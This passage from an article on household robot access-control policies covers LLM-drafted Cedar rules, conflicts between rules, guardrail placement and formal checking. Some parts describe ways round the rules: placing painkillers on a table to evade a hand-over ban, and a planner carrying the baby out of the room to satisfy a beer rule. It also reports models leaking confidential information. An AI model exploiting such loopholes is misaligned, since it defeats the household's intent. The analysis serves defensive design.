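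*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes the typical mistakes. A model asked to write a prohibition may write no deny rule and rely on access being denied by default. It may drop a qualifier such as "for their team", or turn "the assigned nurse" into every nurse, much as "tonight's babysitter" could become anyone who has ever babysat. The paper's system breaks each sentence into parts before it writes code, then runs tests and sends failures back to the model. It produced a working policy for 50.3% of 372 statements, against 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Much of the difference arose because the single prompt usually produced no code. On the 77 statements where both methods produced code, the system scored 90.9% and the single prompt scored 74.0%.

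Whole policies are harder to translate. Zhou and colleagues gave 375 sets of requirements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and used a solver to check the models' Cedar policies. Nearly all of the code was valid, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's met every requirement. The requirements combined roles, thresholds, time limits and overrides, so a policy could fail because of one interaction between rules that were each correct on their own. The test also relied on machine-generated checks, some of which may have been based on a misreading of an ambiguous requirement.

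Specific feedback helped a small model that Zhou and colleagues had trained on Cedar to correct its policies. The model got 42.9% of the policies right at the first attempt and 64.0% after it saw descriptions of the failed checks, with example requests where available. Telling it only that it had failed raised the first-attempt score by two percentage points. A household system could therefore let a model draft the rules, check them exhaustively and return the errors for repair, as long as the system had something correct to check against.

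### Checking without a reference policy

The audit could count errors because each policy came with formal rules that Sarghaleh and Hazrati took as the truth. A family usually has no such reference. The check on 18 requests worked only because the eight right answers were assumed. With five possible recipients, the mother in or out, a hazard or none, and any combination of the other four household members near the requester, the same six objects give

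3 × 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2⁴ = 5,760

requests, including impossible ones in which the mother is both out and standing next to the boyfriend. No parent will answer 5,760 questions.

The permit rules can't serve as the reference either. If the boyfriend brings his own beer, rule 1 permits him to ask for it, but the ban on alcohol while the mother is out is meant to stop that delivery. A soundness check against rule 1 alone would therefore reject the ban. A program can list the deliveries that a new prohibition would block, but a person has to decide which of them the mother wanted to block.

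*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds a reference for checking a policy by having a reviewer approve it in small pieces, with each condition shown in plain English next to its source sentence. If the text doesn't settle whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks the reviewer, which addresses the ambiguity between "can" and "only". It uses the approved pieces to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must not, and a solver checks the model's draft against both limits. In 200 test cases with known correct policies, AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

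In 19 cases, AutoCedar's policy passed all its own checks but was still wrong because the approved reference was wrong. The test requirements were also more explicit than real documents tend to be. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the approval process with human reviewers, and a tired parent might approve a bad condition as readily as a good one.

Some translators for robots ask questions only when they are unsure. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), GPT-4o tried five times to translate each of 12 safety instructions for a moving robot into formal constraints. It was right in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues propose withholding a translation if its meaning changes when it is translated back into English or if repeated attempts disagree. Neither check is likely to help with "Only I can ask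 for medicine" if the translator never sees the heading, since every attempt may then give the same wrong answer.

It would probably help more to show the mother a delivery that the draft would block. She doesn't need to know Cedar to answer "This rule would stop your daughter from getting her hay-fever tablets. Is that what you want?" However, a program can generate this question only if the tablets are already in its data.

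## Checking a robot's whole task and its physical results

The fetch policy treats a delivery as a single act, just as a computer treats a request to open a file. But to fetch something, a robot has to enter rooms, pick the thing up, carry it through the house and let go of it. Any of these steps can break a house rule even when nobody objects to the delivery. Suppose the boyfriend asks for water and the nearest clean glass is on the mother's bedside table. The policy allows the delivery under the added permit for shared things, and none of its rules mentions her bedroom.

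### A fetch as a list of activities

Bayreuther and colleagues write a task as an ordered list of activities, each consisting of an action and the objects it involves. In their assisted-living home, the command "Bring me the bottle from my room" becomes:

```
[enter, room]
[move_to, bottle]
[grasp, bottle]
[move_to, person]
[hand_over, bottle, person]
```

The policy sets conditions for each activity, and the robot may carry out the task only if every activity meets its conditions. Some conditions concern what is physically possible, such as whether a bottle can be grasped, which roboticists call affordances. Others concern permission. For example, the robot may enter a private room only if the person giving the command lives there and is inside. That rule would keep the robot out of the mother's bedroom when the boyfriend wants a glass. It would also stop the robot from fetching the mother's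 own glass from there while she is on the sofa, even though that is when she is most likely to want the robot to go.

Bayreuther and colleagues tried two models for writing such conditions. The newer one is activity-centric access control. *Towards Activity-Centric Access Control for Smart Collaborative Ecosystems* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) proposed it for connected devices on farms, in factories and in homes. It defines an activity as what a device is currently doing, and lets the decision about one activity depend on other activities. A rule can specify who may start the activity, what must happen before it, what must be happening at the same time and what must follow. One of the paper's rules stops a child from turning on a speaker while a parent is watching television in the living area. Another allows pest spraying only twice a week, regardless of who requests it.

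This fits robots well, because a robot's planner already reasons about what must be true before and after each step. In the Karlsruhe version, the robot may load a dish only if the dishwasher is open and has space, and doing so adds one to the number of dishes inside. But Bayreuther and colleagues found the rules cumbersome when an activity involves many objects. The model also has no separate way to express a person's rights, so they had to write those as further conditions.

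Their other attempt uses usage control. The full rule for handing over a bottle is:

```
allowed((S, R), [hand_over, bottle, person]) ⇒
    grasp ∈ affordances(bottle)
  ∧ take ∈ affordances(person)
  ∧ (alcoholic(bottle) ⇒ age(S) ≥ 21)

after the delivery:
    num_drinks(S) ← num_drinks(S) + 1
```

S is the person who gives the command and R is the robot. The arrow after the first line means the robot may hand over the bottle only if all three conditions hold. Like the age test, the drink counter applies to S, not the recipient, so a mother who orders drinks for her guests raises her own count. The counter also goes up for a bottle of water, but no condition uses the counter yet.

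A version closer to what a parent probably wants would test the recipient:

alcoholic(bottle) ⇒ (age(person) ≥ 21 ∧ num_drinks(person) < 2)

The count should then increase only for alcoholic drinks, and before the robot sets off. If it increases after the delivery, two robots in the same home can both check the count, see that one more drink is allowed, and each bring a beer. Wei and Xiong propose solving the same problem in software agents that share a spending limit by requiring each agent to reserve its share of the limit in a single step before it acts.

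### The painkillers on the table

Even the corrected rule applies only when the robot hands something over. Bayreuther and colleagues describe a robot that may not hand a box of painkillers to certain people. One of those people can tell the robot to put the box on a nearby table, then pick it up themselves. The ban doesn't apply because the new task contains a "place" activity instead of "hand_over". The contest's format has the same gap, because a request can name a place as the destination. If somebody sends the acetaminophen to the living-room rug, there is no recipient whose knowledge of handling medicine can be checked under rule 4.

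The household could also ban placing, but then someone could ask the robot to open the medicine drawer and leave it open. Banning the earlier step of grasping the box instead would prevent most of these tricks, but it would also block some good requests. For example, if the daughter isn't allowed painkillers and finds a box of them on the floor near the baby, she couldn't tell the robot to move it to a high shelf.

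The remedy that Bayreuther and colleagues suggest is a rule about the state of the world after the task. The robot must not bring medicine within reach of anyone who may not have it. One way to write this is to forbid a task if, for some person p and item o,

denied(p, o) ∧ reach_after(p, o) ∧ ¬reach_before(p, o)

This covers handing over the medicine, placing it within reach and leaving the drawer open, because each gives the person access to it. It allows the robot to move the box to the shelf. Without the last condition, the robot would refuse every request, even one for water, if a single box was already within the daughter's reach.

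The rule requires the robot to predict what each task will lead to. "Within reach" depends on the person, since a table that a crawling baby can't reach is within reach of one who can pull herself up. It also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. The mother may want painkillers on her bedside table while her daughter is out, and the daughter may come home an hour later. The robot can hardly put medicine anywhere if it has to consider everyone who could ever walk in, but if it considers only the people in the room, anyone can get round the rule by waiting in another room until the medicine has been put down.

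The robot can also change the facts that its rules depend on. Bayreuther and colleagues warn that a robot this versatile might fulfil conditions that nobody should be able to fulfil. For example, if a rule forbids serving beer while the baby is in the room, a planner could decide to carry the baby out and leave her alone somewhere else.

Physical side effects are even harder to predict. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot moving a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot's arm never comes near the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. A rule against breaking things would prevent this only if the robot's prediction included the cord.

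Current systems can predict the next moments of a movement fairly well. *WAtcher* (2026) tests a program that judges whether a robot's proposed action is safe. On actions proposed by the robot's own control model, the program scored 80.2% when given only the current camera views. This score is balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight. Adding images of the predicted future raised it to 85.3%, and adding the exact future from a simulator raised it to 89.9%. Even with the exact future, the program still misjudged about a tenth of the cases.

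These predictions also cover very short periods. The safety filter in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) simulates half a second of movement. If it predicts a violation, it simulates 15 alternatives and executes the one with the fewest predicted violations, even if that number isn't zero. Half a second is long enough to predict a collision but too short to account for a teenager who will be home in an hour. For the painkillers, a stored fact such as "the daughter uses this table" would probably help more than better video prediction.

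### Where to put the check

The fetch policy checks a request before the robot plans anything. This takes little computation, and the robot never moves if the request is denied. But at that point the robot hasn't chosen a glass or a route, so the check can't rule out a trip through the mother's bedroom.

A check inside the planner can cover the whole task. The planner treats permission as one more precondition, like having a free hand, and builds only plans in which every step is allowed. If the nearest glass is in the bedroom and the robot isn't allowed to take it, the robot will take one from the kitchen and still bring the boyfriend his water.

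Other systems check a plan after a language model has written it. RoboGuard, the subject of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A rule against taking a hot pan through the living room would be:

always (carrying(pan) → not in(living_room))

One way to check a plan is to turn the formula into a small state machine and run the plan's steps through it. The plan passes if the machine finishes in an accepting state. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), RoboGuard then builds a controller that reconciles the plan with the rules.

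A check on the plan can catch the table trick, because the plan includes putting the painkillers on the table, but only if someone has recorded that placing an object there lets other people take it. The check will miss unrecorded effects, such as the pull of the cord, and anything that changes once the robot is moving.

Checking again before each action catches some of those changes, such as a dog that wanders in after the robot has made its plan. The same survey describes Safety Chip, which removes any proposed action that would break a temporal rule. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that also reviews the robot's recent steps before each action and can make it replan. But when actions are checked one at a time, a refusal may come late. For example, the check may not stop the robot from putting the painkillers down until it is standing beside the sofa with the box in its hand.

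A check during execution, as in usage control, can stop a beer delivery when the mother leaves. But if the robot stops while holding the beer, the boyfriend can take it out of the gripper. If the robot puts the beer on the nearest table, it does what the rule about reach was meant to prevent. A rule that withdraws permission should therefore also specify where the object goes, in this case back in the fridge.

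Stopping can also cause harm directly. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. A robot that brakes too late may have to either hit someone or spill a hot drink on them. Tsai and colleagues count an abandoned delivery as safe if it ends in a stable state without harming anyone.

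Some filters check individual movements. The one in *CarryOn* (2026) predicts the path of the gripper and whatever it is carrying, and lets the robot make only the movements that come before the first predicted unwanted contact. It could stop the robot from hitting the baby with a bottle of bleach, but it can't determine from distances alone that the robot shouldn't give the baby the bottle.

A household would want at least two of these checks, one on the plan and one during the task. *Soteria* (2026) combines them for software agents and allows plans with branches, such as "bring wine if the mother is home, otherwise juice".

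### A simulated comparison

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated a robot arm on a wheeled base to compare checks made only before a task with checks that continue throughout it. Each of the robot's skills, such as grasping, has a description that lists the permissions it needs, its level of risk and whether the robot can undo it. When the system receives a request to use a skill, it first decides whether the robot may use that skill in the current setting. It then allows the request, refuses it, refers it to a person or modifies it, for example by making the robot grasp more gently near people. A monitor tracks the task, and a recovery component can retry, return the robot to a safe state or call for help.

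Each combination of method and task had 1,000 randomized trials. Half the trials included an unauthorized action, such as entering a forbidden zone or using a restricted object. In the other half, the robot began with a permitted action and then a problem arose, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. "Unsafe continuation" in the table is the share of these problems after which the robot carried on unsafely.

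| Method | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Problems detected during the task | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Constitution-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
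| Full system | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The constitution-style filter imitates AutoRT, a system in which a language model screens proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution". This filter and the RoboGuard-style filter each intercepted as many unauthorized actions as the full system. The tie is less informative because Qin and colleagues rebuilt both designs in their own simulator and gave all three methods the same basic admission and policy checks. Both filters scored zero on detection because neither has a monitor.

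The full system's 61.3% detection rate needs similar care because the simulation has no real sensor. It detects each problem with a preset probability of 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the setting, and these probabilities average 0.60. Qin and colleagues discuss this possible circularity, and reran the trials with detection settings from 0 to 1. Unsafe continuation fell steadily as detection improved. The results show how much a better sensor would help, but not how well a real one would detect problems. With the setting at zero, unsafe continuation was 79.6%, compared with 100% for the methods without a monitor, so about 20 percentage points of the improvement apparently came from something other than detecting problems.

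The lowest detection rate, 24.8%, was for people coming too close, because the simulated monitor checks for people only in the one setting designed for shared spaces. A robot in a home with a baby would presumably use that setting all the time and detect more of these cases, though its score in this simulation would again depend mostly on the probability someone chose.

The system refused no legitimate requests, which Qin and colleagues attribute partly to the simulation's unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions. They also proved that every request must pass through the checks before it reaches the robot. In one set of 1,000 trials, the checks still wrongly approved 17 unauthorized actions.

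The checks before an action took less than a millionth of a second in 99% of cases. A real robot's messaging software would add perhaps 100 to 500 millionths of a second per call, which is still short compared with the time a robot takes to move. Computing time is therefore unlikely to limit how often a robot can repeat the check, though the facts used in the check may be out of date.

Qin and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a physical robot, with noisy sensors and real delays. They generated the human approvals at random, so the trials don't measure how well people would supervise the robot. The trials also don't cover the painkiller problem, because none of the six kinds of problem simulated during a task involves who can reach an object afterwards. The approach also requires the robot to have separate skills to check. Some newer robots use a single model that turns camera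 images and an instruction directly into movements, with no distinct "grasp" or "hand over" request for a policy to refuse.

### Authority over effects

Wei and Xiong, writing about software, reach a similar conclusion to Bayreuther and colleagues. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so anyone who lists the permitted operations has to guess at plans that don't exist yet. In the painkiller case, a person thought of using the table, but a planner told to get the box to the daughter could find the same solution by itself. If the policy blocks "hand_over" and allows "place", the planner will treat placing the box on the table as valid.

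They propose that people authorize effects instead. Before the agent plans, somebody grants it a set of effects for one task, such as "the boyfriend gets a glass of water". Each operation has an effect contract, a list of everything it could bring about, including effects on other people. The system permits an operation c only if

κ(c) ⊆ C

where κ(c) is the contract and C is the set of granted effects. If the operation has no contract, the system refuses it. Wei and Xiong prove that if every contract is complete and every effect passes through an enforcement point, nothing can happen outside the grant.

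Under this scheme, a plan to either hand the daughter painkillers or leave them on her table would fail, because both contracts include her getting the painkillers. The scheme also favours plans that need less authority. The robot could bring the boyfriend his water in a glass from the kitchen or one from the mother's bedroom, but only the second requires access to her room. Wei and Xiong want the planner to look for a plan within the existing grant before it requests a wider grant.

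The contracts are hard to write. The operator of an online service can sign a list of what each operation does, but the effects of "put the box on the table" depend on which table it is, who is home and whether the baby can climb. A contract that lists everything that could happen would include the robot dropping a glass, so the robot could never carry one. If the contract leaves out unlikely effects, the proof no longer applies. Wei and Xiong concede that even for outside software services, engineers have to assemble contracts from incomplete evidence, and that a wrong contract silently breaks the guarantee. A robot would have to build many of its contracts from error-prone physical predictions.

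Wei and Xiong also sort effects by whether anyone can reverse them. They class physical actuation as irreversible, so it requires fresh human approval. If this rule covered every movement, the mother would have to approve each glass of water. A better test for a household would be whether the robot could undo the particular result. It could return a book to the shelf, but not reverse the harm if a child swallowed painkillers. Wei and Xiong treat approval fatigue as a security weakness, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Without measurements from a deployed system, nobody knows how many approvals a day their model would require from a family.

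## Finding and settling conflicts between rules

Suppose the mother phones the robot from work and asks it to take one of her beers to the boyfriend, who is old enough to drink. Rule 1 permits the delivery because the beer is hers. Rule 3 forbids it because she isn't at home. No other rule applies, since the boyfriend can handle a beer, the delivery creates no hazard, and the only people near the mother are her colleagues at the police station.

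Rules 1 and 5 conflict in the same way when the daughter asks for her own chocolate while the dog is at her feet. The birthday jewellery that the 2021 judges asked about raises a similar conflict. According to Robohub, the judges imagined that the baby and the dog were both in the room and that the jewellery could be dangerous for them.

Conflicts like these are common. Under default deny, a forbid rule matters only when a permit rule matches the same request, because the robot would refuse any other request anyway. Rule 1 permits 1,600 of the 5,760 possible requests for the six objects in the earlier table, and at least one forbid rule also matches 1,328 of those. The outcome of about five in six of the owner's requests that Rule 1 permits therefore depends on how the policy settles conflicts.

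### Kinds of conflict

*Policy Conflicts in Home Care Systems* (Wang and Turner, 2008) classifies conflicts between rules for technology that helps older people live at home. In a modality conflict, one rule permits or requires an action that another rule forbids for the same person or device. A program can find these conflicts by comparing the rules. A rule that permits an action does not conflict with one that requires the robot to refrain from it, because the robot can comply with both by refraining.

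Goal conflicts are harder to find because the rules themselves don't contradict each other. The daughter may have chocolate and the boyfriend may have water, but one robot can't fetch both at once. *A Customizable Conflict Resolution and Attribute-Based Access Control Framework for Multi-Robot Systems* (Salimi, Keramat and colleagues, 2023) deals with a simple version in which two people both have permission to drive the same wheeled robot. The system's "exclusive" mode accepts commands from only one of them at a time.

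Two rules can also conflict because the situation that triggers one implies the situation that triggers the other. In an example from Wang and Turner, one rule reminds a resident to close the front door if it is open. A second rule tells her to stay in her room and call for help if somebody has broken the door open. A broken-open door is also open, so during a burglary the system would tell her both to stay in her room and to shut the front door. A check that compares only the names of the two situations would miss this conflict.

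Other conflicts between rules appear only after an action has started. For example, a system may detect a fire while it is reminding a patient to take her medicine. Wang and Turner leave this conflict to the alarm device, which drops the less urgent message. This is simple to build, but the family can't tell from the policy which message will take priority.

Redundancy is the mildest problem. If the mother adds "no beer for the baby" to the fetch policy, the new rule never changes a decision, because rule 4 already blocks deliveries to anyone who can't handle the object. It might still be worth keeping. If somebody later adds the baby to the wrong list, only the new rule will stop the delivery. A checking program should therefore report redundant rules and let a person decide whether to delete them.

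### The same conflict under different combining rules

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a 2024 draft of a long-standing standard for access policies, includes "permit overrides" alongside deny overrides and first applicable. Under permit overrides, one permission is enough to grant a request, even if other rules deny it. Users may also define their own method. A common one is to rank the rules and apply the highest-ranking rule that matches the request.

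The table applies these methods to the mother's beer and the daughter's chocolate. It also includes a bottle of beer that the boyfriend brought and wants while the mother is out. Rule 1 permits that delivery because he owns the bottle, but rule 3 forbids it.

| Combining rule | Mother orders her beer from work | Boyfriend wants his own beer while she is out | Daughter wants her chocolate beside the dog |
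|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Permit overrides | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| First applicable, rules in published order | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| First applicable, rule 1 moved to the end | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Priority order: rule 5, then 1, then 3 | Delivered | Delivered | Refused |

Permit overrides is dangerous for this policy because it disables all four forbid rules. The mother could then have the robot deliver her handgun to the baby. The robot would grant all 1,600 requests that rule 1 permits, compared with 272 under deny overrides.

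Under first applicable, only the position of rule 1 matters. A forbid rule limits what owners can do if it is listed before rule 1 and has no effect if it is listed after. Each of the four forbid rules can go before or after, so the same five sentences can produce 16 different policies.

The two beer columns are identical in every row, because both cases set rule 1 against rule 3. The mother probably wants different answers. She is happy for the boyfriend to have the beer she offered him, but a teenager's boyfriend drinking his own supply while she is at work is just what rule 3 is for. The winning team seems to have agreed about her own order, since its answer on Robohub made an exception for alcohol that she requests herself. No ranking of whole rules can separate the two cases. An exception inside rule 3 can:

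```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"deliver", resource)
when { resource.alcoholic && !context.motherHome }
unless { principal == Person::"mother" };
```

With this change, deny overrides gives the answer she wants in all three columns. The exception is also easier to find than a priority number, because anyone who reads the rule about alcohol will see it.

### Whether a combining rule settles the ethical question

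A good reason to fix the method in advance is that the family can then predict what the robot will do. The robot has to respond to a request somehow, and a combining rule makes it respond the same way every time. Deny overrides can also be defended on moral grounds, because the boyfriend can have his beer later, but poisoning the dog can't be undone. If the mother has thought about the chocolate and decided that the dog's safety matters more than her daughter's ownership of it, deny overrides carries out her decision.

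Often, though, nobody in the house has thought about it. Engineers at AWS gave Cedar its deny-overrides rule with business software in mind, and a family that uses Cedar inherits it. When the robot refuses the mother's phone order, it can cite rule 3, which makes the refusal look like the result of a house rule. But rule 1 was just as relevant, and rule 3 won only because of AWS's convention, which the family never chose.

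The convention matters even more when several people can write rules. Deny overrides lets any one of them veto an action, so the stricter of two parents always wins. Permit overrides lets any one of them authorize an action, so the more lenient parent always wins.

Earlier versions of XACML included another method, "only one applicable", which returned an error instead of a decision if more than one policy applied. The 2024 draft removes it. An error doesn't help someone who is waiting for the robot to bring a glass of water, but reporting conflicts this way would work well while a family is setting up its robot. The fetch policy has one permit rule and four forbid rules, so the mother would have to answer only four questions. She would decide whether an owner's request should prevail when the delivery is hazardous, when it is alcohol and she is out, when the recipient can't handle the object,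 and when it could harm someone nearby. If an answer depends on who is asking, the rule needs an exception.

A combining rule settles the ethical question only to the extent that someone entitled to answer it has considered cases like these. If no such person has, the rule hides that omission. In the fetch household, the mother is supposed to be that person, and many people objected to that.

### When people disagree about who should decide

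The 2021 organisers had planned for eleven judges and also polled 172 members of the public, mostly from the United States. About 43% of them thought the winning design was effective in addressing the ethical challenges of a home robot, and about 40% found it realistic and relatable. Between 38% and 41% were undecided on these questions, and about 18% thought it was neither. About 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. A smaller share wanted the robot to consider the daughter's or the boyfriend's perspective.

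One judge, the mechatronics expert Timothy Lee, asked what would happen if the mother was drunk and made the wrong decision. A poll participant asked about a second adult, as the judges had with the mother's girlfriend: "What happens when there are two parents and they disagree on things?" The five rules don't cover such disagreements.

The poll covered the whole design, so the 60% figure doesn't show which rules people disliked or whom they would have put in charge instead. An earlier poll suggests that people's views on who should be in charge are inconsistent. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reported 325 responses to questions about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking, and Jack, a severely obese stroke patient who asks for junk food. More than three quarters thought the robot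 should obey the patient at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, people split evenly.

The fetch policy depends only on who owns the *object*, so the mother's girlfriend would gain no authority by paying for the robot. One way to give her some say is to let both adults write policies and then settle conflicts between the policies.

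Wang and Turner's system can settle a conflict by choosing the newer rule, the older one or the one whose author feels more strongly about it. Authors record the strength of their preference as a number. In a family, choosing the newer rule would let each parent overrule the other by editing the policy again, and choosing the stronger preference would give both a reason to claim the strongest preference possible.

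When rules from different people or organizations conflict, Wang and Turner preferred to rank whoever wrote the rules. They thought no single ranking suits every situation, so each ranking comes with conditions. In their example, the warden of a housing scheme outranks a tenant only on the volume of the television, and only between 11 pm and 7 am. Two parents could use the same method to give one of them the last word on medicine and the other the last word on screen time, but they would have to agree on this division before recording it. Wang and Turner had not yet tried their system in people's homes.

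Other researchers let the robot weigh the reasons on each side. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, represent each option and each reason as an argument with a base score τ between 0 and 1. Other arguments can support or attack it. The robot adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts the strengths of the attacking ones to get E. The argument's final strength is then:

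```
τ + (1 − τ) · E² / (1 + E²)    if E > 0
τ − τ · E² / (1 + E²)          if E ≤ 0
```

Suppose "serve the beer" and "leave it in the fridge" both start at 0.5. The mother's request supports serving it with a strength of 0.8, and the lack of supervision attacks serving it with a strength of 0.6. E is 0.2, so serving the beer rises to about 0.519 while leaving it stays at 0.5. If the robot picks the stronger option, it serves the boyfriend the beer. If the lack of supervision has a strength of 0.9 instead, serving the beer falls to about 0.495 and the robot leaves it in the fridge.

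This method has two advantages over a fixed ranking. The robot can take new observations into account without anyone rewriting the policy, and it can show people which reasons affected the result. Civit and colleagues demonstrated the method on a case where a caregiver and a care recipient want different things from a robot during the recipient's frailty assessment. They also showed that changing the base scores can change the outcome. Someone therefore has to choose a score for the lack of supervision, and a parent would probably find a rule such as "no alcohol while I'm out" easier to justify than a score of 0.6.

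Sometimes the robot can avoid choosing between conflicting rules. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a care home resident who asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes, where even an open refusal could embarrass him. It recommends that the robot suggest another solution if it can. In the fetch household, the robot could offer to bring the chocolate once someone has taken the dog out of the room. The program that receives the denial could make this offer, since a policy that returns only permit or deny can't.

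### Catching conflicts while people teach the robot

Most families won't read a policy to look for conflicts, so it would help if the robot warned them as they added rules. In *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (2021), Koay, Webster and colleagues tested such warnings near the University of Hertfordshire, in a house with more than 60 sensors. People taught a mobile robot by choosing what it should do and when. Each behaviour had conditions and a priority, and if several could run, the robot chose the one with the highest priority.

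A behaviour b₁ *overrides* another behaviour b₂ if

P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) > π(b₂)

where P is a behaviour's set of conditions and π is its priority. Whenever b₂ could run, so could b₁, and b₁ wins. Suppose one behaviour sends the robot to the kitchen if the fridge door is open, with priority 30. Somebody then teaches it to go to the sofa and announce that the fridge is open if the door is open *and* someone is on the sofa, with priority 10. The robot will never make the announcement. If the priorities are equal, the first behaviour *interferes* with the second, which may or may not run. The program can run these checks on the robot's whole set of behaviours in less than a second.

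The study had 20 participants aged 26 to 69, eight of whom had programmed robots before. They played newly hired technicians who had to set up the robot for an older woman called Ethel. Some of their instructions conflicted. For example, when the kettle was on, the robot had to go to the kitchen and raise its tray under one instruction, but ask Ethel whether she was making tea and then go to the sofa under another. Half the participants had the checker on for the first three tasks and off for the fourth, and the other half had the reverse. With the checker on, the screen showed the two conflicting behaviours and the conditions they shared, and participants could change a behaviour, delete it or ignore the warning. With the checker off, they had to work out for themselves why the robot hadn't done what they taught it.

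Participants agreed more strongly that the system helped them understand interference when they had the checker, with an average of 4.45 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 without it. They also agreed more strongly that it helped them resolve inconsistent instructions, at 4.0 compared with 3.3. Both differences were statistically significant. General usability ratings were about the same, at 80 and 78 out of 100, so the warnings apparently didn't make the system harder to use. Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of technical background, but a study of 20 people could easily miss one. The ratings are also participants' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a count of the conflicts they fixed correctly.

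The checker compares two behaviours only if one's conditions include all of the other's, so it misses some conflicts. Ethel's robot also had an instruction to go to the sofa when she sat there. If she sits down while the kettle is boiling, that instruction conflicts with the one to go to the kitchen, but the checker gives no warning because neither set of conditions contains the other. In the fetch household, it would miss the conflict between rules 1 and 3 for the same reason, since not everything the mother owns is alcoholic. To find such conflicts, a program has to check whether any possible request meets the conditions of both rules, which an SMT solver can do.

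### Letting a model choose between values

A robot controlled by an AI model could also judge each conflict as it arises, without a ranking. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested how such models choose. Their benchmark has 8,707 household scenarios, each with an image from the robot's point of view, a short description and several reasonable actions (59,612 in total). In one scenario, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop up the water before someone slips, or it could comfort her.

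Language models wrote the scenarios and actions, starting from profiles of real survey respondents in 64 countries. They also predicted how the people involved would react to each action, and used those reactions to label the value that the action prioritizes. The labels therefore reflect language models' predictions of what people care about. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic quality control, and one reviewed every image that had passed it.

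Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that roboticists commonly use. These models take both images and text. When they could choose freely, they tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy. By contrast, more participants in the 2021 poll apparently valued privacy than physical safety. However, they all came from the United States or Canada and may not have believed that a home robot could hurt anyone. A family that cares a lot about privacy might want to change the model's priorities.

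Telling a model which value to put first worked badly. Models chose the correct action 65% to 80% of the time when the requested value matched the action they already preferred, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted with their preference. Picking at random would have scored about 20%. This was partly because models didn't always recognize which value an action served, but even when they did, they followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

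After Han and colleagues trained one small model on part of the benchmark, its accuracy on conflicting instructions in scenarios it hadn't seen rose from 18% to 78%. However, the same generator produced both the training and test scenarios.

Han and colleagues didn't compare the models with a fixed order of values, so their results can't show which makes better choices overall. If the family has decided that privacy comes first, a fixed order should do better, because a short program can follow it every time as long as each action is labeled correctly. Labeling the actions is the hard part, and a model might do it well. If the family hasn't decided, the comparison is less clear. A rule that puts safety before privacy would send the robot into an occupied bathroom to pick up a damp towel, while a model might keep the robot outside until the room is free. The benchmark can't test how well models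 handle such cases, because it doesn't mark any of the freely chosen actions as right or wrong.

The ten models did not include the leading general-purpose systems, but those also have trouble keeping to an order of authority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with conflicting instructions from office workers with stated levels of authority. In one example, a chief executive wants to halt development of a new product while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Even frontier models often applied the order of authority inconsistently. In separate tests, the models leaked more confidential information as conversations went on. A robot that relies on a model's judgment might eventually give the diary to a boyfriend who asks for it every evening, whereas the fetch policy will deny every request for the same reason.

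## Proving properties of a household policy

Because the fetch policy always gives the same answer to the same request, a family can find out what it will do before the robot moves. They could try a few examples, but it is better to state a property, such as "the robot delivers no alcohol while the mother is out", and have a program search for a request that breaks it. If the program shows that no such request exists, it has proved the property. Hu and colleagues recommend such checks in their 2017 guide, because enforcing a policy correctly does little good if the policy doesn't express what its writers want.

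### How a checker searches for a bad request

The checker first turns the policy into a formula. For the five published rules, the robot may make a delivery if:

```
Allow = (the requester owns the object)
      ∧ ¬createsHazard
      ∧ ¬(alcoholic ∧ ¬motherHome)
      ∧ recipient ∈ canHandle
      ∧ (couldHarm ∩ nearRequester = ∅)
```

The first line is the permit rule, and each of the others states that one forbid rule doesn't match. The checker then adds the opposite of the property. To test the alcohol ban, it looks for a request that satisfies

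Allow ∧ alcoholic ∧ ¬motherHome

Any request that fits is a counterexample, which the family can read and argue about.

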